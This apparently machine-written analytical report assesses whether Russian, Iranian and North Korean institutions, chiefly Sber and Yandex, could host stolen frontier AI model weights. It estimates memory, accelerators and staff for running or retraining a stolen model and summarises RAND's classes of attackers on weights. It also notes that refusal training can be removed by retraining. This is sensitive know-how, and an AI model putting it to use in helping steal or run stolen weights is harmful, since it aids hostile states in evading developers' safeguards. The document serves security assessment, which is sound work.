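# Russian, Iranian and North Korean institutions that could host stolen frontier AI models

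## What it means to host a stolen model

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude has billions of them, and together they determine how it answers whatever a person types. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) private and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers publish weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are usually called open-weight models.

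Security specialists have warned for some years that a state might steal the weights of a frontier model. To use the model, an organisation would then have to host it, which means loading the weights onto suitable computers, keeping those computers running and giving people a way to use the model. In Russia, Iran and North Korea, the possible hosts include a bank, an internet company, intelligence services, a military force and universities, and their ability to do this differs greatly.

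### What a thief gets

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who can read them can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original. The developer still has its own set, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy. Size is the main physical obstacle to copying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect.

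The weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimated that inference, or running a finished model to get answers, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). In RAND's view, someone with the weights would otherwise need only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which they might work out from the weights themselves. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, added some understanding of machine learning to the list in a 2024 interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

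That judgement suits RAND's purpose, which was to help developers guard their models, but it is less useful for judging potential hosts, because the inference costs it treats as minor account for most of the difference between candidates. Inference costs roughly half a cent per thousand tokens for a company that already has accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs) and keeps them busy. An intelligence unit with no data centre, in a country that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to, faces a different price, if it can get the chips at all.

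Several things stay behind with the developer, including its serving software, the programs that spread a model across many accelerators and feed it requests. A host could instead use a free alternative, such as the open-source engine SGLang. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) concerns a commercial AI service that ran on SGLang. Such software supports architectures that its programmers know about, so a host would probably need to do some engineering before it could run a secret model with an unusual design.

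The safeguards outside the model also stay with the developer: the filters that check requests and answers, the logs, and the staff who close suspicious accounts. Nevo argued that none of these matter once somebody runs the model independently. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. That training is stored in the weights, but he did not expect it to hold against someone able to retrain the model.

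A thief who takes a model does not get the people who built it. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs a developer's model on its own, among the settings in which weights need protection. The host of a stolen model is in that organisation's position, but has no supplier to help when the system breaks and does not receive next year's version. Nevo thought a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He added that if someone wants one specific harmful thing from the model, it makes no difference to them that a better one comes out some months later.

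### Thief, host and user

In a hypothetical country, an army unit copies the weights of an American model onto a drive. The unit has sixty people who are good at breaking into networks, and a room of ordinary servers. It gives the drive to the state telephone company, whose engineers run the model in a data centre they already have. The foreign ministry gets forty accounts and uses them to sort through intercepted mail. The army unit is the thief, the telephone company is the host and the ministry is the user. One organisation could fill all three roles, or the host could rent its hardware from somebody else, but the roles require different skills, so it is useful to consider them separately.

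A host's needs also depend on the level of hosting. Private use requires only a few copies of the model for one organisation, but even one copy can take many accelerators because a terabyte of weights does not fit in the memory of one. A public service for many customers needs much more hardware, as well as engineers on call day and night. A modest round of further training to change or improve the model can take less hardware than a public service, but it requires people with rarer skills. Further training is also the only way to keep the stolen model from falling behind, other than stealing a newer one.

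Two Russian companies, Sber and Yandex, already train their own language models. Sber, the country's largest bank, is majority-owned by the state and develops the GigaChat models. Yandex runs the leading Russian search engine and a cloud-computing business, and builds the models behind its assistant, Alice. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the SVR, its civilian foreign intelligence service, both hack foreign targets. In Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is a military force with its own intelligence, cyber, research and business arms, and universities such as Sharif University of Technology in Tehran train many of the country's engineers. North Korea's candidate is the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), its main foreign intelligence and hacking body, which reports have referred to by a longer name since September 2025.

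The intelligence services on this list are the most obvious thieves, but they would not necessarily be the hosts, because stealing a model and running it take different resources. The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, illustrates the difference. As Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, a group backed by Russia's foreign intelligence service used a routine software update to plant backdoors in 18,000 organisations, picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention, and went undetected for about 14 months. A human operator controlled each of those intrusions by hand. The work took skill, patience and a lot of staff time, but it did not require a large number of accelerators or people who know how to keep a very large model running across them. A service that lacks both could hire the staff, or it could give the weights to a company that has the hardware and expertise, in which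 case the company would be the host.

Public reports so far mostly show these hackers using models that other people host. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a group using AI at nearly every stage of an espionage campaign against Ukrainian officials. The group's methods matched those of the SolarWinds group, also called Midnight Blizzard. Google found the Iranian group APT42 using its Gemini models to research victims and write deceptive emails, and the North Korean group UNC2970 using them to plan attacks, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI said that state hackers need not own the most advanced models because "what matters is access".

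This evidence shows that the demand is real, but also that hackers can meet a fair part of it without stealing or hosting anything. Hackers who rely on an American company for a model can be monitored or cut off. Open-weight models already avoid this problem, so hackers have less reason to steal a model, though they still have some.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks on weights by the resources behind them into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes apply to operations, so one state can appear in more than one. Nevo gave the rough staff and budget figures below in the interview.

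| Class | RAND's description | People | Budget for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Often one person, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Often dozens, or one insider | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hundreds | Up to $10 million |
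| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Possibly thousands | Perhaps $1 billion |

Nevo named Russia and China as states with many groups at OC4. He said most countries can't go beyond OC4, while a few extremely capable ones carry out a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. A reasonable first guess is that the best Iranian and North Korean operations are around OC3 or OC4. North Korea doesn't fit neatly into one level, because TrendAI's researchers describe its operatives taking remote jobs inside foreign companies under false identities. Such an operative has the state backing of OC4 and the insider access of OC3.

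Developers were not ready for the upper classes of attacker in 2024. RAND catalogued 38 routes to the weights and judged eight of them likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5. It considered full protection against OC5 impossible at the time. To illustrate the insider problem, Nevo calculated that if fifty employees can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, a little over a third. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about weak attackers but hardly at all about strong ones. Some thought ordinary good practice would stop any state, while others thought no physically possible defence would. Nevo rejected both extremes and admitted to "huge uncertainty" in between.

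All of this measures the ability to steal. A place in OC4 is no evidence that an organisation could run what it took.

Official warnings in 2026 have turned to a related activity, distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies said six Chinese firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. RAND counted distillation among its routes to the weights because the distiller ends up with some of the original's abilities. But a distiller never holds the original weights, and since it must already be able to train a model, it has largely shown that it can host one.

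### The record of thefts

As of mid-November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing a frontier model's weights. Any claim about who would host a stolen model is therefore an assessment.

RAND counted one clear case, and possibly a second, of a leading model leaking permanently. Meta's language model leaked online in 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a client of the French company Mistral anonymously posted a model called Miqu, which was better than the models Mistral gave away but was not its best. Mistral's chief executive said the company had distributed the model openly to clients, and he jokingly suggested that the poster add a credit. According to Nevo, people with access chose to share the models in both cases, and no state was involved.

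In autumn 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Alper reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and noted that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are known. The companies did not immediately respond.

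The closest recent case to the theft of a frontier model is at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open models for other businesses. Intruders breached it twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed the earlier breach on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The business magazine Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement, reported that model weights were stolen in the later one. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Bloomberg story, instead links "partially created" models to the earlier breach and adds that nobody has identified the later intruders. Since Fireworks works with open models, the files may well have been versions that customers had adapted. No public evidence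 links the breaches to a state or to a frontier developer's secret weights.

The lack of a publicly known theft does not establish that no frontier model has been stolen. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND added that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A successful theft could therefore have happened without outsiders knowing, though this is not evidence that one did.

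### Three questions, and how good the answers are

Three questions matter in judging a possible host. The first is whether it can run the model, and at which level (private use, public service or further training). The second is why it would want to, given what it can already use. The third is how much safety discipline it would have, meaning the habit of testing a model before use, limiting who and what the model can reach, monitoring it and stopping it when it misbehaves. A developer does much of this for its own customers, but a host with stolen weights has to do all of it itself.

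Public evidence on these institutions is uneven, so it helps to grade it. Official records rank highest, including indictments, sanctions listings, company filings and formal government statements about who did what. An indictment is still an accusation, and American agencies have their own interests, but they make specific claims under their own names and can suffer for being wrong. Independent measurements, such as an outside test of a model or a count of the machines in a data centre, rank second only because there are so few of them for secretive institutions. Where they exist, they are better evidence of technical capacity than any official statement. Claims that a company or state makes about itself or its enemies rank third, such as Sber's account of its own models and Anthropic's account of the hackers it caught. Claims from a single anonymous source rank last.

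A claim does not move up this scale by being repeated. RAND reports that North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. The footnote cites a 2015 BBC article about a defector's warnings. The figure may be right, but it is still an old allegation rather than a measurement, even when it appears in a careful study.

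## Estimating the hardware and staff a host needs

Even without inside information, an analyst can work out what a Russian intelligence service or an Iranian university would need to run a particular model. The calculation starts with memory, because a model that does not fit in the memory of the host's accelerators will run very slowly, if at all.

### Memory for the weights

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, a common precision for storing models, each parameter takes two bytes. Rounding to 8 bits reduces that to one byte, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to half a byte. A billion parameters at 8 bits therefore take one gigabyte (GB). The parameter count can also be estimated from the file size, so a stolen file of two terabytes would hold about a trillion parameters at 16 bits,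 or two trillion at 8.

The leading closed developers do not disclose the size of their models, so this example uses an open-weight one, Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview. It has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active at any moment, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat3*, Sber's listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model card for the model's successor, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, gives the same figures. The weights need about 1,404 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 702 GB at 8 bits and 351 GB at 4 bits. A common type of AI server has eight accelerators with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, so the 8-bit version is slightly too big for one server, while the 4-bit version leaves 289 GB free.

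Real models roughly follow this rule. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean phone company SK Telecom reports that a similar model, with 688 billion parameters, needs at least 646 GB of memory at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits. Since 646 GB is less than the 688 GB the rule predicts at 8 bits, the company is probably counting in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones. The figures then convert to roughly 694 GB and 397 GB. The 8-bit figure nearly matches the rule, but the 4-bit figure is about 15% above it because some parts of the model stay at higher precision and the compressed parts need extra scaling numbers. With the same margin, GigaChat at 4 bits would need about 405 GB.

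Compression lowered the average score of SK Telecom's model on eleven tests only slightly, from 78.95 to 78.19. The largest losses, about 2.5 points, were in mathematics. But the company had designed the model to tolerate compression, so a stolen model might lose more.

The host also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once, and its size also depends heavily on the model's design. According to Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* needs roughly a quarter as much cache per token as version 3.1. NVIDIA reports a 90% reduction between two generations of the Chinese DeepSeek models. An analyst can't know how much cache a secret model needs per token, so the memory for its weights is best treated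 as a minimum for the total.

### Total and active parameters

GigaChat's two parameter counts differ because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 5% in GigaChat's case). Most layers of such a model contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. In SK Telecom's model, each of these layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token, plus one more that is always on.

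The host has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory the host needs, while active parameters determine most of the computing work per token. Estimating GigaChat's memory from its active parameters gives 18 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on one good graphics card but is only about a twentieth of what the model needs.

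### Why a pile of old cards is slow

Judged by memory alone, 22 cards of 16 GB or 44 cards of 8 GB could hold the 4-bit version of GigaChat. The 15% margin raises those numbers to 26 and 51, which still leaves no memory for the text being processed. These counts matter for North Korea because its researchers' papers mention old Nvidia cards.

Enough memory does not make such a collection fast. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out a simple model of the time that a group of accelerators takes to produce one token:

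time per token = (layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + the longer of reading time and arithmetic time

The first part is the time that cards spend waiting for each other, because they have to combine their results several times in every layer. The last part is the time each card takes to read its share of the weights from its own memory and do the calculations. Old cards are slower at both of these tasks.

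Erdil counts four exchanges per layer for a standard design split across many accelerators. SK Telecom's model has 61 layers, which would make 244 exchanges for every token. On the fast links in a modern AI server, Erdil's approximation gives about 7 millionths of a second per exchange among 22 accelerators, so the waiting adds less than two thousandths of a second per token. If the accelerators instead sit in ordinary computers on an office network and each exchange takes a thousandth of a second, the waiting alone adds almost a quarter of a second per token, and the model writes about three words a second. At that speed, a model that produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take about 40 minutes.

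Buying more cards would not necessarily help. Each card would have less data to read, but exchanges among more cards take longer, so past a certain number the whole group slows down. That number is lower when the links are slow. This is a problem for a host whose cards have little memory, because it needs many of them to hold the model. Some ways of dividing a model need fewer exchanges, but they leave most of the cards idle while one works.

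Old cards also make it hard to serve several people at once. An efficient server handles many requests each time it reads the weights, but if the weights almost fill the memory, there is little room for other people's text. Old cards might be tolerable for one patient analyst, but they would not suit a department.

### A model three times as large

A model three times GigaChat's size would have about 2.1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, its weights would need 2,106 GB of memory, which would take four of the eight-accelerator servers. At 4 bits, they would need 1,053 GB by the simple rule and about 1,215 GB with the margin. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves very little memory for the text being processed. On old cards, the 4-bit weights would need at least 66 cards with 16 GB each or 132 with 8 GB each.

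Open-weight models have already passed this size. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 4-bit compression among the model's features. At that precision the rule gives 1,400 GB, or about 1,610 GB with the margin, so three servers could hold the weights with about 300 GB left for text.

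### What each level of hosting takes

Private use of a GigaChat-sized model takes tens of accelerators at most. In MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), an entry on a Russian language-model leaderboard, Sber's team reported running the model at 8 bits on 32 Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each, which together have more than three times the memory the weights need. This is Sber's own account of one test, and the example on the model card uses only 16 accelerators.

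One modern server can do a lot of work for a small organisation. SK Telecom tested its model, compressed to 4 bits, on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with 120,000 tokens of input (about 90,000 words), and asked for 1,000 tokens in return. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, the server handled 20,300 tokens a second. At that rate it could read and summarise a book-length document every six seconds, or more than 14,000 a day. An intelligence service sorting intercepted mail might need only one server for a model of this size.

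A host would need people to maintain its servers and network, and at least one engineer who can make serving software work with an unfamiliar model. Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* directs users to additions for two popular serving programs, because the standard versions did not yet support the new design. For a secret model, the host's staff would have to write such additions themselves.

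For a public service, the estimate must start from demand, since companies rarely publish how many accelerators serve their customers. Suppose a million people use the service each day, and at the busiest moment one in a hundred is waiting for an answer, making 10,000 requests at once. At 32 requests per server, as in SK Telecom's test, the host needs 313 servers, or about 2,500 accelerators. Most conversations are much shorter than a book, so each server could handle more of them, and several hundred accelerators might be enough. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a Substack post, reports that even Moonshot, which develops Kimi, had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power.

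A public service also needs more staff if it runs around the clock. Filling one post at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A host with separate posts for the data centre, the network, the serving software and security soon employs dozens of people.

The hardware needed for further training falls between the two. SK Telecom's training system kept 12 bytes for each parameter: four for the parameter, four for the gradient (the direction in which to change it) and four for running averages that steady the process. At that rate, GigaChat would need about 8,400 GB, twelve times what it needs to run at 8 bits. That means at least 106 accelerators with 80 GB each, or 14 full servers, and more to make room for the training text. A host that changes only a small part of the weights needs less.

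Training from scratch takes far more computing than further training. SK Telecom used 512 B200s for about 70 days on the phase that included more than 95% of its model's training text. Someone with stolen weights can skip that phase, so a reasonable estimate for a serious round of further training is hundreds of accelerators for days or weeks.

Fixing some training faults takes rarer skills, which a good data-centre administrator would probably lack. In one stage of SK Telecom's training, the model wrote answers and learned from their scores. One program generated the answers and another updated the weights. The programs rounded numbers differently, so training became unstable and collapsed, even with a known technique for correcting such mismatches. The engineers fixed the problem by modifying Nvidia's training software. They also had to rebuild the system that generated the answers, because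 the standard one was designed for small models.

The table gives these estimates, assuming accelerators with at least 80 GB of memory each. The staff numbers are rough judgements based on the work involved, because developers seldom publish the size of their teams.

| Level | 702 billion parameters | 2.1 trillion parameters | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private use | 8 to 32 accelerators | 16 to 96 | 5 to 10, including an engineer who can adapt serving software |
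| Public service, a million daily users | Several hundred to 2,500 | About 1,000 to 7,500 | Dozens, mostly engineers who keep large systems running |
| Further training | About 110 to several hundred | About 320 to 1,000 | 10 to 30, with experience of training across many accelerators |

### How counts of chips go wrong

Setting these requirements against what an institution owns is the harder half of the job, because most public numbers about chips describe something else.

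Companies and governments announce purchases years before the machines work, and some never arrive. An analyst who counts announced chips as installed will usually find that the building can't support that many. For example, if each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 10,000 announced accelerators would need 15 megawatts, but a site with a 3-megawatt connection can run 2,000 at most.

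Peak speed, the most arithmetic a manufacturer says a chip can do in a second, causes a different kind of error, because a chip that answers one person spends most of its time reading weights. By Erdil's formula for a simple model at 16 bits, a chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 3 trillion bytes a second would have to answer about 330 requests together to keep its arithmetic units busy. With one request, it uses about 0.3% of its advertised speed. Speed also depends on the model and its precision. In SK Telecom's tests of its own models, the same B200 server processed anywhere from 9,100 to 20,300 tokens a second on book-length inputs. An analyst who relied on peak speed would expect a fast service with spare capacity, and would be puzzled by waiting lists and strict limits on use.

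A national total overstates the chips available to any one institution, because no single body controls them all. An analyst who credits a bank, a search company and an intelligence service each with the country's 10,000 accelerators has counted every chip three times. Many of those chips will already be in use, as Sber's are in running GigaChat for its customers. If a country's 1,000 accelerators were spread evenly over 200 university laboratories, each laboratory would have five 80 GB cards, and their combined 400 GB could not hold even the 4-bit GigaChat. A count can instead be too low if it leaves out the machines that an institution rents.

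## Sber and Yandex as hosts

Sber and Yandex already train large language models, run them day and night and sell access to them, which is most of what a host would have to do. Neither company publishes how many accelerators it has, and that number determines how large a stolen model it could run and for how many people.

### Sber

The Russian state owns half of Sber plus one share. German Gref, a former economy minister, has run the bank since 2007 and has built technology businesses around it. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, by the economist Kiselev (2026), describes Sber's GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. The United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber in April 2022, and Britain and the European Union froze its assets the same year.

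Sber clearly has the staff for a serious round of further training. This takes only 10 to 30 people with the right experience, and Sber released three versions of a very large model between November 2025 and July 2026. CNews' *Сбербанк в 3 раза увеличил найм на направления, связанные с ИИ* (2026) reports, from the bank's own figures, that Sber hired 279 machine-learning specialists and 95 people for other AI roles in the first nine months of 2026. It also hired 616 data labellers, who prepare and grade training examples. An older recruiting page, Sber's *Vacancies in AI*, puts the bank's "AI Community" at 2,000 experts, though many of them may work on ordinary banking software.

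The recruiting page also advertises a cluster of 1,900 GPUs. The page mentions interns hired in 2022, so the figure is several years old. It is close to the combined GPU count of the two supercomputers Sber built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine: Christofari (2019), with about 1,200 Nvidia V100s, and Christofari Neo (2021), with about 800 of the newer A100s.

Sber's Christofari supercomputers predate the war and use older Nvidia chips, as Bryanski writes of Russia's supercomputers in general in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, a Reuters report of November 2026. Sber has since obtained newer chips. Its entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* on the MERA leaderboard lists 32 H100s, which Nvidia began shipping only in the autumn of 2022. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* also points to newer hardware, because Sber trained that model at every stage in FP8, an 8-bit format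 that the H100 has circuits for but the older A100 lacks.

The amount of training gives a rough minimum for the number of newer chips. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 28 billion active parameters. The model card for its predecessor, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, reports about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text that other models wrote) in the training data. If Sber trained the new model on only that many tokens, the work came to:

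6 × 28 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 27,000 days for this computation, so 270 of them would need 100 days. The real training data also included books, code and academic papers, and Sber ran many smaller experiments alongside the main training. Sber therefore probably owns or rents at least several hundred H100s or similar chips, and it could have well over a thousand.

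### Yandex

Until 2024 Yandex belonged to a Dutch company, Yandex N.V. That July the parent completed the sale of its Russian business, for about 475 billion roubles, to a group of Russian investors that included the company's managers. The Dutch company kept several businesses outside Russia, including a cloud service for AI, and renamed itself Nebius. The Russian state has no controlling stake in Yandex, though Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, joined the company as an adviser in late 2022. At the time of the sale, neither the United States nor the European Union had imposed blocking sanctions on Yandex itself, but Western export controls on advanced chips do apply to it.

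Yandex lost staff in the split. Nebius started with about 1,300 employees, many of them engineers who had built Yandex's own systems. Kiselev notes that Nebius has since signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power, which no company based in Russia could have won. The loss of staff was small compared with the workforce that remained. Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026) lists 95,000 employees, of whom 40.6%, or nearly 39,000, are developers. But the people who left included specialists in AI data centres, whose skills a host would need.

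Nebius also has hardware that an analyst might wrongly credit to Yandex. TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists *ISEG*, a machine with H100s installed in 2023, under Nebius. Its 218,880 listed cores include 132 units in each H100 and 96 processor cores in each server. That works out to exactly 190 servers with eight H100s each, or 1,520 H100s.

Yandex's three supercomputers in the same ranking, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, entered it in 2021. The same arithmetic gives them about 3,700 A100s in total. Like Sber, Yandex seems to have acquired newer chips. According to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сэкономит 4,8 млрд рублей за счет оптимизации обучения нейросетей* (2026), the company switched to FP8 and its training became 30% faster, which would be hard to achieve on A100s. The article also describes YCCL, Yandex's software for moving data between accelerators, which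 doubled the speed of those exchanges in training. The figures are Yandex's own, but a very large model requires this kind of work.

Electricity and buildings are less of a constraint than chips. According to the annual report, Yandex has four large data centres with a combined capacity of more than 200 megawatts. The Nebius machine drew 1.32 megawatts in its TOP500 test, less than 1% of that capacity. CNews' *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports that Yandex is planning its data centres as campuses of up to 180 megawatts and adding liquid cooling for AI equipment.

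Ukrainian drones can reach the buildings, however. After attacks in 2026, Yandex began moving its three supercomputers to new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). The company said the machines were undamaged and would continue training models.

Those models belong to the Alice AI family. Yandex keeps the main one closed. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026) reported that Yandex presented an experimental mixture-of-experts model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, in September 2026. By Yandex's count, about 36 million people used Alice's chat service in December 2025. Yandex also sells models to other businesses. Yandex Cloud (2026) reports 64,000 clients, who put 597 billion tokens through its AI platform in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier.

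### Where new chips would come from

Russia makes no advanced AI chips, so both companies depend on their existing stocks and on shrinking imports. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian firm Kodik that the number of GPU servers reaching the country without the manufacturers' consent fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times rose from two months to six. This is one firm's estimate, and large buyers may have channels that Kodik can't see, but it is consistent with public statements by Sber's managers about a shortage.

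Existing stocks also wear out. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) points out that, without the manufacturer's support, a fault can mean replacing a whole machine. Owners must then keep spares or gradually lose capacity. A host running a stolen model on its last few hundred good accelerators would face the same choice.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. During Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026) reports that he said Sber was not yet using any, although the newspaper's sources said it had begun testing them in September 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* says that Sber relies on a mix of stockpiled Western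 chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products. Gref was in a better position to know, and if he was right, GigaChat still ran on Western chips at that point. A person familiar with his talks in China told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive.

Chinese companies want the same chips. Bryanski reported in May that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese chip, which still trails Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware puts ByteDance's orders for one version, the 950PR, at $5.6 billion. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of them in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, was struggling with faulty chips and a production cycle of about eight months. Still, a public service with a GigaChat-sized model and a million daily users would need 2,500 accelerators by the upper estimate, a third of one per cent of Huawei's target. Huawei could supply that many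 if Beijing wanted Sber to have them. Gref's talks produced no deal, which suggests that Russia is a low priority.

The Russian technology group T1 ran more than 1,000 tests of over 20 models on alternatives to Nvidia. Chinese accelerators cut the cost of running document assistants by a factor of 2 to 2.5 at similar quality, but T1 still recommended Nvidia for training and for running the very largest models, according to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026). A stolen frontier model would be one of those very large models. Other Russian firms have tested a server with eight Chinese GPUs and plan to sell it from 2027, but Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reported that the industry expected no mass replacement of Nvidia.

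Domestic production won't fill the gap soon. Sber paid 27 billion roubles in January 2026 for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element makes chips for defence and industry. Tom's Hardware notes that Russia's most advanced chipmaking project aims for a 65-nanometre process by 2030, about 25 years behind the leaders.

Sber or Yandex could also run models abroad. After the drone attacks, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres with the security services' permission. Kazakhstan's president has invited both companies to expand there, and a Kazakh bank has announced an order for up to 300 Nvidia B300 servers. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said it will move anything. Kazakhstan would be a strange place to run a stolen model, because the evidence would be in a country that is courting Nvidia.

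### Six to nine months behind?

In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, said that the United States and China were about six to nine months ahead of Russia in AI. He expected the gap to grow, mainly because sanctions limited Russia's access to computing power. *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025) also reports that he considered GigaChat 2 Max comparable to ChatGPT 4.0 and the new GigaChat Ultra Preview on par with ChatGPT 5.0.

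Sber's own tests contradict that comparison. The model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* gives results for both models Vedyakhin mentioned. The preview scored lower than GigaChat 2 Max on each of four tests of chat quality, averaging 43.6 against 59.1. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the preview solved 13% of the problems. Three months before Vedyakhin spoke, OpenAI had reported a score of about 95% for GPT-5 on the 2025 competition. Much of that difference is because GPT-5 reasons at length before answering, but ChatGPT's users get the benefit of that reasoning.

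GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which Sber released in July 2026 with its weights, is a much better model. These are some of Sber's own results for it, next to a Chinese rival:

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (long tasks at a command line) | 9 | 13.48 | 29.21 |
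| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 49.29 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 73.61 | 75.68 | 81.1 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, so Sber was about seven months behind it on the average score. This fits Gref's estimate in September 2026, reported by Kommersant, that Russia trailed China by about half a year and China trailed the United States by the same amount. The comparison with V3.2 favors Sber, though, because Sber tested the model without its reasoning mode.

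The lag behind American models looks longer. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 33.4% for the version it had released in June. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's score falls between the two, which puts it about 21 to 25 months behind. None of these models reasons at length before answering, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although the companies used different software to run the test. Because GigaChat is newer, its training data may include some of the test problems, which would make the true lag longer.

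Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra does much better in conversation. Sber reports scores of 62.9 and 69.5 for it in two Russian-language chat comparisons against GPT-5. If those figures are win rates, the judges preferred GigaChat's answers more often than not. Its base model (the version before training on instructions and tasks) also beats the base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer but smaller Chinese model, on Sber's averages for general knowledge, mathematics and code. GigaChat's weakness is in long practical tasks, which developers mostly teach in the later stages of training.

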